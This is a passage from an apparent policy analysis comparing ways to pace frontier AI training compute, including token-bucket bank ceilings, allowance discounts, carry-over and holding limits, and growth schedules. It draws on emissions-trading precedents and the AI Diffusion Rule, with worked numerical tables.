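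The estimates are more useful for predicting what developers will do. If saved allowances gain value through better algorithms faster than they lose it through the discount, a developer that isn't in a hurry gains by waiting. It would then hoard allowances, which the discount is mainly meant to prevent. The regulator could work out two rates, one that cancels the likely gain and one that keeps the bank at a tolerable size, and use the higher. Keeping the bank to at most 6 units requires a second rate of 1/6, or about 17% a month, which is higher than any figure in the table. A hard ceiling on the bank would limit its size more directly. If later evidence supports a different rate, the regulator should apply it only to allowances it hasn't yet issued, so that developers don't rush to use their savings before the change.

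### Do penalties on saving push use forward?

Any penalty on saving encourages developers to train sooner, and critics can object that this is the opposite of what pacing is for. Brokers told EPA that flow control gave plants more reason to act on a surplus than free banking did. Under a discount of 10% a month, a developer with 6 saved units loses 0.6 units in the first month of waiting. It may prefer to start a mediocre run now, much as federal agencies spend on mediocre projects when their budgets are about to lapse.

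The harm from this depends on when allowances arrive. Suppose the regulator issues all 12 units on 1 January and they begin to decay immediately, at a continuous rate of 10% a month. A developer that trains at full speed from the first day can use 10.5 units before they run out, while one that spreads its training evenly over the year can use only 6.2. The discount would then penalize the steady training that the regulator wants and cause a surge every January.

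If the regulator issues 1 unit a month and forbids borrowing, the developer can't use an allowance before it arrives. Even the most impatient developer, using each unit on the day it arrives, trains at the intended pace of 1 unit a month. The penalty can make the developer use an allowance earlier, but no earlier than its date of issue. Flow control similarly avoided the January problem because it never discounted allowances of the current season.

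There is no sign in the NOx markets that the discount brought emissions forward. Plants kept saving allowances even when they could use only about a quarter of their savings at full value. This is weak evidence, because many plants had pollution controls that they would have run anyway, and a discounted allowance still kept half its value. A steeper discount might have changed their behavior. In Holland and Moore's model, firms tend to emit early even without a penalty on saving, because they prefer to put off the cost of abatement. Competition probably gives AI developers a similar preference for training now.

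A developer that pauses to investigate a safety problem still loses some of its saved allowances under any discount, so it may be tempted to cut the investigation short. The regulator can remove most of that temptation by exempting the first month or two of savings, as the northeastern states did with their 10% threshold. If the regulator issued allowances monthly, exempted 2 units and discounted the rest by 10%, a developer could pause for six weeks without losing any. The exemption would also make a larger surge possible, because a developer that saved for long enough could build up 12 units instead of 10.

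## Limits on the size of the bank

A hard ceiling on saved allowances is simpler than a discount. The developer's savings keep their full value until its bank reaches the ceiling, and it loses any allowances above that. Network engineers have used a similar rule, called a token bucket, since the 1980s to control how much data a computer may send at once.

### The token bucket

A token bucket fills with tokens at a steady rate, and each request to an online service takes one out. As antirez explains, the rule has two settings, the bucket's capacity and its refill rate. The program stores only the time of the last request and the number of tokens at that time. When a new request arrives, the program adds the tokens due since then, up to the bucket's capacity. It then removes one token, or rejects the request if the bucket is empty.

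For training, the tokens are allowances. Let r be the number of units that arrive each month and b the most that the developer can hold. At the start of any interval it has at most b units, and during the interval it receives r more each month. Its use U between times s and t therefore satisfies

U(s, t) ≤ b + r(t − s).

Including the hardware limit of h units a month, the surge bound is

B(L) = min(hL, b + rL).

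Conversely, if the bucket starts full and a developer's use satisfies the inequality over every interval, the bucket never runs out. A regulator can therefore decide how large a surge it can accept and then choose b and r to match.

With 1 unit arriving evenly over each month and a bucket that holds 3, the developer can train at full speed for a month, using 4 units, and then has to slow to 1 unit a month. It can use at most 9 units in six months and 15 in a year. A 12-unit run takes nine months and a 24-unit run takes 21. (If each unit arrives in a lump on the first of the month, the 12-unit run takes eight and a half months.)

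These results are close to those of the weighted total with a three-month time constant, which also keeps a developer from getting more than 3 units ahead of a steady pace. However, a developer loses less from a short pause under the bucket. A developer that delays for six weeks loses about a third of a unit under a decay rate that holds the bank to 3 units, but nothing under the bucket, provided the bucket had room for 1.5 units when the delay began.

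The bucket is also equivalent to a short expiry date. If a developer hands in its oldest allowances first, its bank always consists of the newest ones it has received, so a bank of more than 3 units would have to include allowances more than three months old. When allowances are issued at a steady rate, a ceiling of 3 units and a lifetime of three months therefore remove the same allowances at the same time. The two rules differ once developers can trade, because an expiry date doesn't limit how many allowances one company can collect.

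In antirez's code, a new user starts with a full bucket. A regulator should start every developer with an empty bucket, because otherwise they could all surge on the first day of the scheme.

### When the bank is full

The main weakness of a ceiling is that a developer with a full bank again has an incentive to use allowances rather than lose them. But in the example only 1 new unit arrives each month, so the developer can avoid any loss by using 1 unit a month, which is the pace the regulator wants.

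If the developer plans to pause training, it has a reason to use more compute beforehand. A small ceiling on the bank limits this surge but doesn't remove the incentive for it. With a full bank, the developer would forfeit 1.5 units of allowance during a six-week pause, so it might use 1.5 units of its savings first. If the ceiling is 3 units, it can't draw down more than 3, however long the planned pause. If the ceiling is 12, it might try to use all 12 before a year without training.

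The same ceiling determines how long a developer can pause without losing any allowance, which is b/r months if the bank starts empty (three months in the example). Raising the ceiling enough to protect one more month of a safety pause also adds one month's allowance to the largest possible surge.

A ceiling also makes it hard to recover from a failed run. Suppose a developer with a full bank of 3 units starts a 12-unit run and finds after 6 units that corrupted data have ruined it. The developer has taken three months to use those 6 units and has none left. It can train the replacement only as fast as new allowances arrive, so it finishes fifteen months after it started the failed run. Under the three-year account, the same developer finished in four and a half months.

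Raising the ceiling to 6 units would let a developer whose run failed finish after twelve months, but a successful run would take six months instead of nine, so the failure would still delay the developer by six months. The regulator could lend allowances to developers in this position, to be repaid from later issues. An automatic right to borrow c units would make the surge bound b + c + rL, the same as if the bank were c units larger. Requiring approval for each loan would allow fewer surges, but an official would have to decide which runs had really failed.

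### Carry-over limits with yearly issue

Regulators more often limit how much a company can carry from one year into the next. This works badly if the whole year's allowances arrive at once. Suppose the developer receives 12 units every 1 January and can carry over at most 3. If it saves 3 from the first year, it has 15 to use in the second. It can then use 27 units in six and three quarter months by starting in early September, using all 15 by the end of December, and using the third year's 12 by the end of March.

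A developer that receives 12 units of allowance a year and can't carry any over can use at most 24 around New Year. More generally, with a yearly issue A and a carry-over limit c, it can use at most 2A + c around one year boundary. The carry-over limit therefore only controls how much carry-over adds to the surge that calendar-year allowances already permit. To reduce that underlying surge, the regulator has to issue allowances gradually.

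Carry-over reduces the December rush. A developer with 8 units left at the end of October would have to use only 5 by the end of the year to avoid a loss, instead of all 8. But under the token bucket, 5 units would never lapse on the same date.

South Korea and China have carry-over limits of a peculiar kind, because a company earns the right to save by selling. South Korea introduced its version after companies had held on to surplus allowances and left buyers with too few. A company's carry-over limit is

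carry-over = m × (allowances sold − allowances bought),

where m is a multiple that the government sets. The multiple was three at first and had come down to one by 2023. After the allowance price fell sharply, the government raised it to three again. The market's fourth phase began in 2026 and appears to keep a limit of this type.

China limited carry-over for the first time in its allocation plan for 2023 and 2024. A company could convert surplus allowances from 2024 and earlier into 2025 allowances up to

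10,000 tons + 1.5 × net sales.

A company with a surplus of 260,000 tons could keep the most by selling 100,000 and carrying over the other 160,000. If it sold nothing, it could carry over only 10,000. The formula covered net sales in 2024 and 2025. The environment ministry writes such terms into its allocation plans, so later plans can change them.

These rules gave holders a strong reason to sell. The Chinese price roughly halved between January and October 2025, probably in part because companies sold allowances to earn carry-over. Both governments wanted more trading, but the formulas would suit pacing very badly. Suppose a cautious developer has 10 surplus units in December and the Chinese multiple applies, without the fixed amount. It sells 4 so that it can keep the other 6. The buyer has negative net sales and can't carry anything over, so the 4 units move from a developer that had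 chosen to wait to one that has to use them before the year ends.

### Holding limits in California

California instead limits how many allowances a company can hold at any time. Its aim is to stop anyone from cornering the market. If Q is the year's total budget in millions of tons, the limit in millions is

0.1 × 25 + 0.025 × (Q − 25).

With a budget of 300 million allowances, one holder can have up to about 9.4 million, or 3.1%. The limit covers current and past vintages together, and a separate limit applies to each future vintage. A large emitter may need more than this to cover its own emissions, so the state exempts some of the allowances that companies hold in accounts used only for compliance. The market opened in 2013 with holding limits, and the legislature has extended it to 2045.

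In *Holding Limits in California's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Cap-and-Trade Market*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2013) advised California to rely less on a single holding limit and more on how a company's holdings compared with the allowances it would have to surrender. They also wanted the state to let companies trade allowances from their compliance accounts in some circumstances.

In *Elements of emission market design*, Shobe, Holt and Huetteman (2014) tested several features of the Californian market in economic experiments. Tight holding limits substantially reduced banking. In an earlier version of the paper, *Emission Market Design*, they explained that this made the market less liquid and left traders less able to smooth prices over time. Prices varied more and the market became less efficient.

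These are mostly drawbacks for an emissions regulator. A pacing regulator wants less banking, so the main finding is encouraging for it, although an experimental market can't show how AI developers would behave. Price swings would still do some harm, for instance to a developer that urgently needed to retrain a defective model.

### Trade and affiliated companies

Once developers can trade, a holding limit doesn't limit how much compute each one uses. As with lending under a rolling window, one developer could take over three others' monthly units and train at full speed all year without holding more than a day's supply at a time.

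Without trade, limiting the bank has the same effect as limiting use. With trade, the regulator needs to give each developer a second bucket, which tracks its actual compute use and can't be refilled by buying allowances. If this second bucket held 3 units and refilled at 1.5 units a month, a developer could buy up to half as many allowances as it received, but could never use more than 12 units in any six months.

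A developer can also try to get around a ceiling by dividing itself up. It could split its 1 unit a month among four subsidiaries, each with its own ceiling of 3 units. Together they could save 12 units, and the group could again finish a 12-unit run in three months. Rate limiters have the same problem. If each of several servers keeps its own count, antirez warns, a user can send the full quota to each one, so the servers have to share one count.

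One remedy is to set the ceiling as a number of months' worth of the allowances a company is issued, instead of a fixed number of units. Each subsidiary could then hold three months' worth, or 0.75 units, and the group would gain nothing by splitting. Borenstein and colleagues similarly advise judging holdings relative to the size of the company's obligation. However, a developer that received ten times the allowances could save ten times as many, so a regulator worried about the absolute size of a training run would also need a fixed ceiling.

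Another remedy is to count affiliated companies as one. In California, companies linked by majority ownership share a single holding limit. A 50% test might miss important ties between AI companies. Microsoft, for example, has supplied much of OpenAI's computing but owned about 27% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. Companies with no ownership link could also get around the limit if one stored allowances for the other and promised to sell them on the day a training run began. California forbids companies to hold allowances on someone else's behalf, but a regulator may find it hard to tell a hidden storage agreement from an ordinary sale. A limit on each developer's metered use would apply in both cases, provided the regulator could tell whose models the chips were training.

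### Limits on the whole market

A regulator can also respond to the total number of saved allowances, whoever holds them. The EU carbon market does this through its Market Stability Reserve, which has operated since 2019. Each year the European Commission calculates N, the number of unused allowances in circulation. If N is above 833 million, it withholds from future auctions

min(N − 833 million, 0.24 × N).

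The 24% rate applies above 1,096 million, where the two amounts are equal. If N falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million allowances for auction. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts the surplus at 1,023 million at the end of 2025, so the reserve will take in 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. A year earlier the surplus was 1,148 million, so the 24% rate applied.

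Companies carried 1,750 million unused allowances into 2013, so the surplus has fallen by about two fifths in thirteen years. The reserve contributed to this, but the EU also lowered its cap and brought aviation and shipping into the calculation. The surplus is still large enough that the reserve continues to withhold allowances.

The reserve never takes away allowances that someone already holds, so it is a weak defense against a surge. Suppose four developers receive 12 units a year each, and one of them has saved 24 while the others have saved nothing. If the regulator withheld 24% of the total bank from the next year's issue, it would issue 5.76 fewer units, or 1.44 fewer to each developer, so the three that had trained steadily would bear most of the cut. The developer with the large bank could still use 34.56 units that year, compared with 36 without the rule.

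A regulator also has to decide what happens to the allowances it withholds. Since 2023 the EU has canceled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, more than 3 billion so far. After EU leaders raised concerns about energy prices in March 2026, the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations. The member states preferred to suspend them until the end of 2030 and then set the threshold at 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). In October negotiators for the member states and Parliament agreed to keep the cancellations but raise the threshold to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*.

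Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The Council of member states still had to adopt it, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. A wider review of the market, including the reserve, is also under way. A pacing regulator that kept withheld allowances in a reserve could expect similar pressure to release them, most likely when developers were most eager to train. The regulator could avoid this pressure by canceling the allowances immediately.

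The RGGI states used a slower method. They let power plants keep their surplus but lowered later caps to make up for it. For allowances left over from before 2021, the yearly cut was

(allowances held − allowances owed) / 5,

and the states applied it from 2021 to 2025. This removed about 95 million allowances from future issues, after two earlier adjustments had removed roughly 57 million and 82 million. The surplus still came to about 67 million in July 2025, which RGGI compares with no target. That is almost as much as the 69.8 million allowances that the ten states behind the new rules plan to issue for 2027. The new rules make no further adjustment for banked allowances, which remain valid.

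If a developer had saved 15 units, the same method would reduce its issue from 12 to 9 units a year for five years. By the end of that time, the developer would have used no more than the intended total. But the method would do very little to prevent a surge, because the developer could still use 24 units in the first year, only 3 fewer than without the adjustment.

EPA planned to reduce the bank directly in its Good Neighbor Plan, a 2023 rule on smog that crosses state lines. From 2024 it was to "recalibrate" the bank every year. If all saved allowances together exceeded 21% of the summer's budget, each holder would keep only

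its own bank × (0.21 × budget / total bank).

The target was to fall to 10.5% in 2030. It would have set a firm upper limit on the bank, whereas progressive flow control let the bank keep growing at a discount. But under both, a holder's loss depended on what everyone else had saved. Suppose one of the four developers has saved 24 units, and the other three have each saved 1.5 during a six-week safety delay. If the target is about 10 units, each developer keeps 35% of its savings. The first keeps 8.5 units, and the three that delayed keep about half a unit each. If each developer could instead bank up to 3 units, the first would keep 3 and the others would keep all of their 1.5.

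The recalibration seems never to have happened. Courts had already blocked the plan in some states, and EPA had stayed its requirements in twelve, by the time the Supreme Court suspended it in June 2024. The first recalibration was due shortly afterward. EPA responded to the Supreme Court with a further stay (*Federal Good Neighbor Plan for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality*, 2024). The American Public Power Association reported that EPA would withdraw the plan's 2024 allowances and let plants in ten states convert their banked allowances.

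EPA announced in March 2025 that it would roll back the plan. The appeals court paused the legal challenges that April, and EPA proposed the first phase of the rollback in January 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules* (2026). Judge Rao noted in a D.C. Circuit (2025) statement that EPA intended to finish any replacement by the fall of 2026. So nobody knows whether plants would have rushed to use or sell their allowances before each recalibration.

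### Limits on drawing down the bank

The regulator can limit how fast a developer uses its savings instead of how much it saves. EPA's older interstate programs for summer NOx have a similar limit. If the plants in a state together exceed the state's budget by more than 21% in a season, the owners responsible have to hand in three allowances instead of one for each ton above that level. This limit did not depend on the Good Neighbor Plan, so it stayed in force after the plan's suspension.

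Under the formula, a single developer with 24 saved units and 12 new ones could use 14.5 units at the normal one-for-one rate. The other 21.5 would cover 7.2 more, at about three for one, for a total of 21.7 in the year. If the regulator set a firm limit instead of a higher rate, the developer would have to stop at 14.5. But if the regulator counted by calendar year, the developer could use 14.5 units just before New Year and another 14.5 just after, so a draw-down limit should apply continuously.

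Suppose the developer can take at most d units a month from its bank, in addition to the r units that arrive. Its surge bound is then

B(L) = min(hL, (r + d)L, b + rL),

where the last term disappears if the bank has no ceiling. With r = 1 and d = 0.5, the developer can never use more than 1.5 units a month. If it has saved 24 units, it needs four years to use them up.

This rule never makes savings lapse, so it gives the developer no reason to rush. It also helps more than a ceiling does after a failed run, at least for a developer with a large bank. The developer that lost 6 units to corrupted data would finish its second attempt twelve months after it first started, compared with fifteen under a ceiling of 3 units. But a developer with large savings can train at one and a half times the intended pace for years, so the limit makes a surge less sharp but longer.

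The table compares the main designs. The last column assumes that the developer has saved enough never to run out.

| | 12 each January, carry over 3 | 3 a quarter, carry over 3 | 1 a month, bank of 6 | 1 a month, bank of 3 | 1 a month, no ceiling, draw down 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most compute in 1 month (units) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| In 3 months | 12 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| In 6 months | 24 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
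| In 12 months | 27 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Fastest 12-unit run (months) | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Fastest 24-unit run (months) | 6 | 16.5 | 18 | 21 | 16 |

A ceiling of 3 units works better over a year, while the draw-down limit works better over one to three months. A regulator can use both. If the bank holds at most 3 units and the developer can take out at most 1 a month, the developer can use at most 2 units in any month instead of 4. Adding the draw-down limit doesn't change how much the developer can use over three months or more, so its 12-unit run still takes nine months.

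## Limits that rise over time

A limit on growth raises the allowance every year. At Nardo's 0.2 OOM a year, the developer in the example would receive 12 units in the first year, 19 in the second, 30.1 in the third and 47.8 in the fourth. The regulator can raise the allowance by 58% every 1 January, or by a little each month. The monthly increase is

10^(0.2/12) − 1 ≈ 3.9%.

Suppose the regulator issues allowances monthly. If the limit rises once a year, the developer gets 1 unit a month through December and 1.58 a month from January. If the limit rises every month but the total for each year is the same, the developer gets 0.80 units in the first January, 1.22 in December and 1.27 in the following January.

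### When to start a run

A developer is ready on 1 October to start a 12-unit run. It has no savings and uses allowances as they arrive. It can start immediately or wait for the new year:

| | Yearly step | Monthly ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on 1 October | finishes around 21 June | finishes around 1 July |
| Starts on 1 January | finishes around 18 August | finishes around 6 September |

Waiting gains nothing under either schedule, because the developer gets the higher rate from January whenever it started.

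The step does reward waiting if the regulator caps the size of each run according to its start date. A run that starts in December can then use 12 units, while one that starts on 1 January can use 19. Whether the developer waits depends on how much it values size compared with speed. If a step raises the cap by a fraction s, and a run larger by a fraction v is worth one month's delay, the longest wait the developer will accept is

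w = ln(1 + s) / ln(1 + v) months.

A developer that would accept a month's delay for a 10% larger run would wait up to 4.8 months for the annual increase. It would hold any run that is ready after early August until New Year, and other developers that made the same calculation would start theirs on the same day. With quarterly steps of 12%, the longest wait is about five weeks, and with monthly steps it is 12 days. If runs become ready evenly over the year, about 40% of them are delayed in all three cases, so smaller steps make delays shorter but not rarer. The regulator can remove the incentive to wait by applying each day's cap to the compute a model has used so far. A run that started in October would then reach 12 units on 31 December and could continue to 19 by late February.

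Yearly steps also weaken some of the other rules. Under a calendar account, the developer can use 12 units before New Year and 19 after it, or 31 in all. A step gives rolling windows a shared reset date, which they otherwise lack. Every developer whose 12-month window was full on 31 December has 7 units of room on 1 January, whereas a ramp would give it about half a unit in the first month.

The ramp's main drawback is that the limit changes every month, which makes contracts and audits slightly harder. This seems minor, because a regulator that already issues allowances monthly would only have to publish the amounts in advance.

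### Saving and borrowing

Growth in the allowance makes savings matter less. Twelve units saved from the first year would double a later year's supply if the allowance stayed constant, but they add only 40% to the third year's 30.1 units. Growth makes borrowing matter more, because a developer can double its first-year supply by borrowing 12 units from the third year and give up only 40% of that year's supply.

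Rising limits make a multi-year period without interim checks more dangerous. The first three years' allowances total 61.2 units. If the regulator compares use with allowances only at the end of the three years, the developer can run at full speed from the start and use 48 units in the first year instead of the scheduled 12. That would bring forward the growth that the schedule was supposed to spread out.

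A bank limit also has to rise with the allowance. A fixed limit of 3 units holds three months' issue in the first year, 1.9 months' in the second and only 1.2 months' in the third, by which time it is too small to cover a six-week pause. A limit set at three months' issue keeps that protection, but the largest possible surge then grows by 58% a year, as the allowance does.

### Limits based on past use

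Under a published schedule, nothing a developer does changes its future limits. A regulator could instead let each developer use 58% more than it used the year before:

Aₙ₊₁ = 1.58 × Uₙ,

where A is the year's limit and U is actual use. This has an obvious political attraction, since the regulator doesn't have to decide how much each company deserves and nobody has to cut back at the start. A developer that always uses its full limit gets the same 12, 19 and 30.1 units as under the schedule.

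But each unit of compute a developer uses now raises its later limits. If the developer keeps using its full limit, one extra unit this year adds 1.6 units next year, 2.5 the year after and 4.0 in the third year, about 8 in all, so it benefits even from a run that is otherwise worthless. A developer with 8 units left at the end of October would lose them by waiting, along with 12.7 units of next year's limit. The incentive to use extra compute is strongest before the scheme begins. If the regulator announced that the coming year would be the base year, a developer that had planned to use 12 units could run its chips all year, use 48, and start with a limit of 76 instead of 19.

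Restraint also carries forward, by lowering later limits. A developer that pauses for six weeks and doesn't catch up uses 10.5 units instead of 12, so every later limit is 12.5% lower. At 58% annual growth, that sets it back three and a half months permanently. A six-month pause halves every later limit. This is a serious flaw in a pacing rule, because it discourages developers from stopping to investigate a safety problem when those that do will stay behind those that don't.

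A rolling base doesn't solve this. Suppose use in the last 12 months may not exceed 1.58 times use in the 12 months before that. A unit used on 31 December no longer raises the limit the next morning, so a year-end rush has no special advantage. But the unit still raises the limit by 1.58 units a year later. The anniversary effect of rolling windows also gets worse, because each burst allows a larger one the following year.

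A multi-year base helps more. If the limit depends on average use over the previous three years, the multiplier has to be 2.34 to produce the same 58% growth, because the average lags behind a rising series. The two versions compare as follows:

| | Based on last year's use | Based on the last three years' average |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance gained over three years from one extra unit | 8.1 units | 4.7 units |
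| Cut in next year's limit after a six-month pause | 50% | 25% |
| Cut in the long run | 50% | 29% |

Averaging weakens the incentive to waste compute, but each wasted unit still adds almost five units to later limits. Basing the limit on the highest of the last three years doesn't protect a developer that pauses either. A developer with a limit of 12 units would have used about 7.6 the year before. If it pauses for six months, that earlier year remains its highest, so its next limit is 12 again instead of 19. A single inflated year would also count in full under this rule.

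A regulator that wants to account for past compute use should therefore do so only once. It can choose a base period that ended before anyone proposed the rule, set each developer's starting allowance from its use in that period, and raise all the allowances on a published schedule. This still penalizes a developer that was cautious in the base period, but it can't change anyone's behavior afterward. Newcomers need a separate allocation because their allowance would otherwise start at zero and stay there.

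### Hardware that grows faster than the allowance

The example has so far kept hardware capacity fixed at 4 units a month. If the stock of chips grows faster than the allowance, a developer can use up each year's allowance in less and less time.

How fast the stock will grow is uncertain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modeled how long rival countries could sustain a mutual pause in frontier AI, and assumed that installed compute doubles every six months. That is a fourfold increase each year. The allowance grows by a factor of 1.58, so the ratio of hardware to allowance rises by

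4 / 1.58 ≈ 2.5 times a year.

| Year | Annual allowance (units) | Hardware capacity (units a month) | Annual capacity divided by allowance | Time to use the year's allowance at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3 months |
| 2 | 19.0 | 16 | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 30.1 | 64 | 25 | 2 weeks |
| 4 | 47.8 | 256 | 64 | 6 days |

Under a calendar account, a developer could use the third and fourth years' allowances back to back in about three weeks.

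A company could keep buying chips beyond what it is allowed to use for training, because the same chips also serve customers. In Gan's model, customer service, capability research and safety research draw on one stock of compute, which keeps growing during a pause. A developer could buy chips for its customers and switch some of them to training when it wanted a surge. By the fourth year, the whole year's allowance would take less than 2% of the year's capacity, so a tenth of the chips could use it up in two months.

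Gan assumes the six-month doubling rather than estimating it, and a limit on training might well slow chip purchases. The ratio would rise by only 26% a year if hardware doubled every year, and would stay constant if it doubled every 18 months. Progress also grows more slowly than compute. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the gap in pace between a developer at full speed and one that keeps to its allowance grows about 1.6 times a year rather than 2.5.

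The regulator could keep the ratio of allowance to hardware constant by raising the allowance as fast as the hardware grows, but that would mean a fourfold increase, or 0.6 orders of magnitude, each year. Training runs were already growing at roughly that pace when Nardo proposed a limit, so the rule would slow them very little. If the allowance grows more slowly than the hardware, the accounting rule has to restrain end-of-period surges, as scarce hardware does at first.

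Some rules can do this much better than others. The next table gives the most compute a developer could use in one month, in months of its current allowance. It leaves out the small effect of growth within the window.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 10 | 25 | 64 |
| One year's allowance per calendar year | 4 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| One year's allowance in any 12 months | 4 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
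| Monthly issue, bank of three months' issue | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, drawing down at most one month's issue a month | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first year, the calendar account, the rolling year and the bank limit look equally good over one month, because hardware limits the developer. Two years later, the calendar account permits six times as much compute as the bank limit. A regulator that tested its rule only on the first year's data could easily conclude that an annual limit was enough.

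Gan finds a similar effect between countries. At the start of a mutual pause, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After two years of growth in installed compute, it would need 5.74 months. In the paper's main example, with other conditions fixed, both countries have enough reason to keep the agreement only through month 18.9.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

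The United States has written quotas for AI compute that rose on a published schedule, though they applied to chips in other countries and not to training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was an export regulation from the last days of the Biden administration. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which adds up their computing speed. It left eighteen close allies largely unrestricted, kept existing restrictions on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set caps for most other countries.

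The country cap did not rise. Each country could have up to 790 million TPP of installed chips for the whole of 2025 to 2027, and the US government could raise this by up to 100% for a country that gave security assurances. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts the basic cap into about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and stresses that it was not an annual quota. (One passage of the rule muddies this by saying that officials would total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year".)

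An earlier draft had a country cap that rose over time. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* (2025) reported figures of 507 million TPP for 2025 and 1,020 million by 2027. The final version let a country install 56% more than the draft in the first year but 23% less by the third. A single flat cap removes the reason to wait for the next increase, but it lets a country install its full allowance at the start.

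Companies from these countries that met strict security requirements could apply for a separate cap, which applied to each company in each country and rose quarterly:

| Quarter | Company cap (million TPP) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 50% |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 33% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 25% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 20% |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 42% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 29% |
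| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 23% |
| 2027 Q1 to Q4 | 5,064 | 19%, then none |

The final figure is equivalent to about 320,000 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the caps to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. It published caps for three years so that companies could plan, but set none for later years. The cap grew eightfold in two years, or 0.45 orders of magnitude a year. Because it rose by fixed amounts within each year, its percentage increases were very uneven. A company at its limit in March 2026 would therefore have had much more to gain from the next quarter than one at its limit in December 2025.

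These caps limited the total stock of installed chips in each quarter. Chips that failed or that the owner resold stopped counting. Unused allowance carried over, so a company that bought nothing in 2025 could install the full 1,899 million TPP in January 2026. A cap on a stock therefore needs no separate carry-over provision and gives companies no reason to rush before the end of a quarter, but it does not limit how fast they can use the allowance they have left.

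The rule also contained an ordinary calendar-year quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) allowed a buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. A buyer could have taken one full quota in late December and another in early January.

Another provision tied a company's limit to its own size. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could get a general authorization to build data centers abroad, but could place no more than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group. Buying more chips at home would have raised the limit abroad, but a company would have had to add about 14 units of computing power in total to gain room for one, so buying chips just to raise the limit would rarely have been worthwhile. Limits based on past use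 are so easy to exploit because their multiplier is greater than one, which means each extra unit of use raises the later limit by more than one unit.

The start date for counting exports was well chosen. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, but exports counted toward the caps from 13 January, when the rule took effect. A buyer that rushed to import chips before May would only have used up its country's cap sooner.

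The rule was never enforced, so it provides no evidence on whether companies would have waited for the larger steps or bunched small orders around New Year. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule formally remained in place for another year and a half, until a new regulation on remote access to chips rescinded it in November 2026, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports the new regulation's statement that the old rule "has never been enforced".

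The design is still useful, because a cap on installed chips limits the hardware available for a surge. If a regulator let a developer's chips grow only as fast as its allowance, the ratio in the example would stay at 4. The company caps in the AI Diffusion Rule would have been too loose for this, since they grew eightfold over two years, while an allowance rising by 0.2 OOM a year would grow two and a half times. A tighter cap would also restrict the chips that serve customers, which a limit on training does not affect.

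## How the designs perform on frontier training runs

The table compares all the accounting rules, holding the developer's hardware at 4 units a month and its allowance at 12 units a year. Most of the figures come from the earlier examples, but two of the rules are new combinations.

Under one bank limit, the developer receives 1 unit a month and can bank at most 1.5, just enough to hold the allowance from a six-week pause. A 12-unit run that starts with a full bank then takes ten and a half months.

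The other design combines a yearly rolling window with a quarterly one. The developer can use 12 units in any 12 months, but no more than 6 in any 3 months. It can use 6 units in six weeks, wait until three months after it started, and use the other 6 in the next six weeks, so a 12-unit run takes 4.5 months. A 24-unit run takes 16.5 months, because the developer has to wait 7.5 months after the first half before the yearly window allows it to start the second.

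The longest forced stop is the longest the developer must go without training after using everything the rule permits as quickly as it can. The last column lists the records an auditor needs to check compliance afterward. Under any of the rules, the regulator also needs a live meter to stop a run in progress.

| Rule | Most in 3 months (units) | In 6 months | In 12 months | Fastest 12-unit run (months) | Fastest 24-unit run (months) | Longest forced stop (months) | Records needed |
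|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 12 | 24 | 48 | 3 | 6 | 0 | None |
| 12 per calendar year | 12 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yearly totals |
| 3 per calendar quarter | 6 | 9 | 15 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 2.25 | Quarterly totals |
| 12 each January, unlimited banking | 12 | 24 | 48 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yearly totals and bank |
| 12 each January, carry over 3 | 12 | 24 | 27 | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yearly totals and bank |
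| 36 per three years, 50% checks | 12 | 24 | 48 | 3 | 6 | 21 | Yearly totals |
| 36 per three years, 18 in any 12 months | 12 | 18 | 18 | 3 | 13.5 | 19.5 | Daily use |
| 12 in any 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 9 | Daily use |
| 3 in any 3 months | 3 | 6 | 12 | 9.75 | 21.75 | 2.25 | Daily use |
| 2, 4 and 12 in any 1, 3 and 12 months | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 4.5 | Daily use |
| Weighted total, τ = 3 months | 5.6 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 9.4 | 21.4 | 0 | One running total |
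| 1 a month, valid one year | 12 | 18 | 24 | 3 | 11.5 | 0.75 | Bank by month of issue |
| 1 a month, 10% monthly decay | 11.6 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 0 | Running bank balance |
| 1 a month, draw down 0.5 a month | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 0 | Bank balance and daily use |
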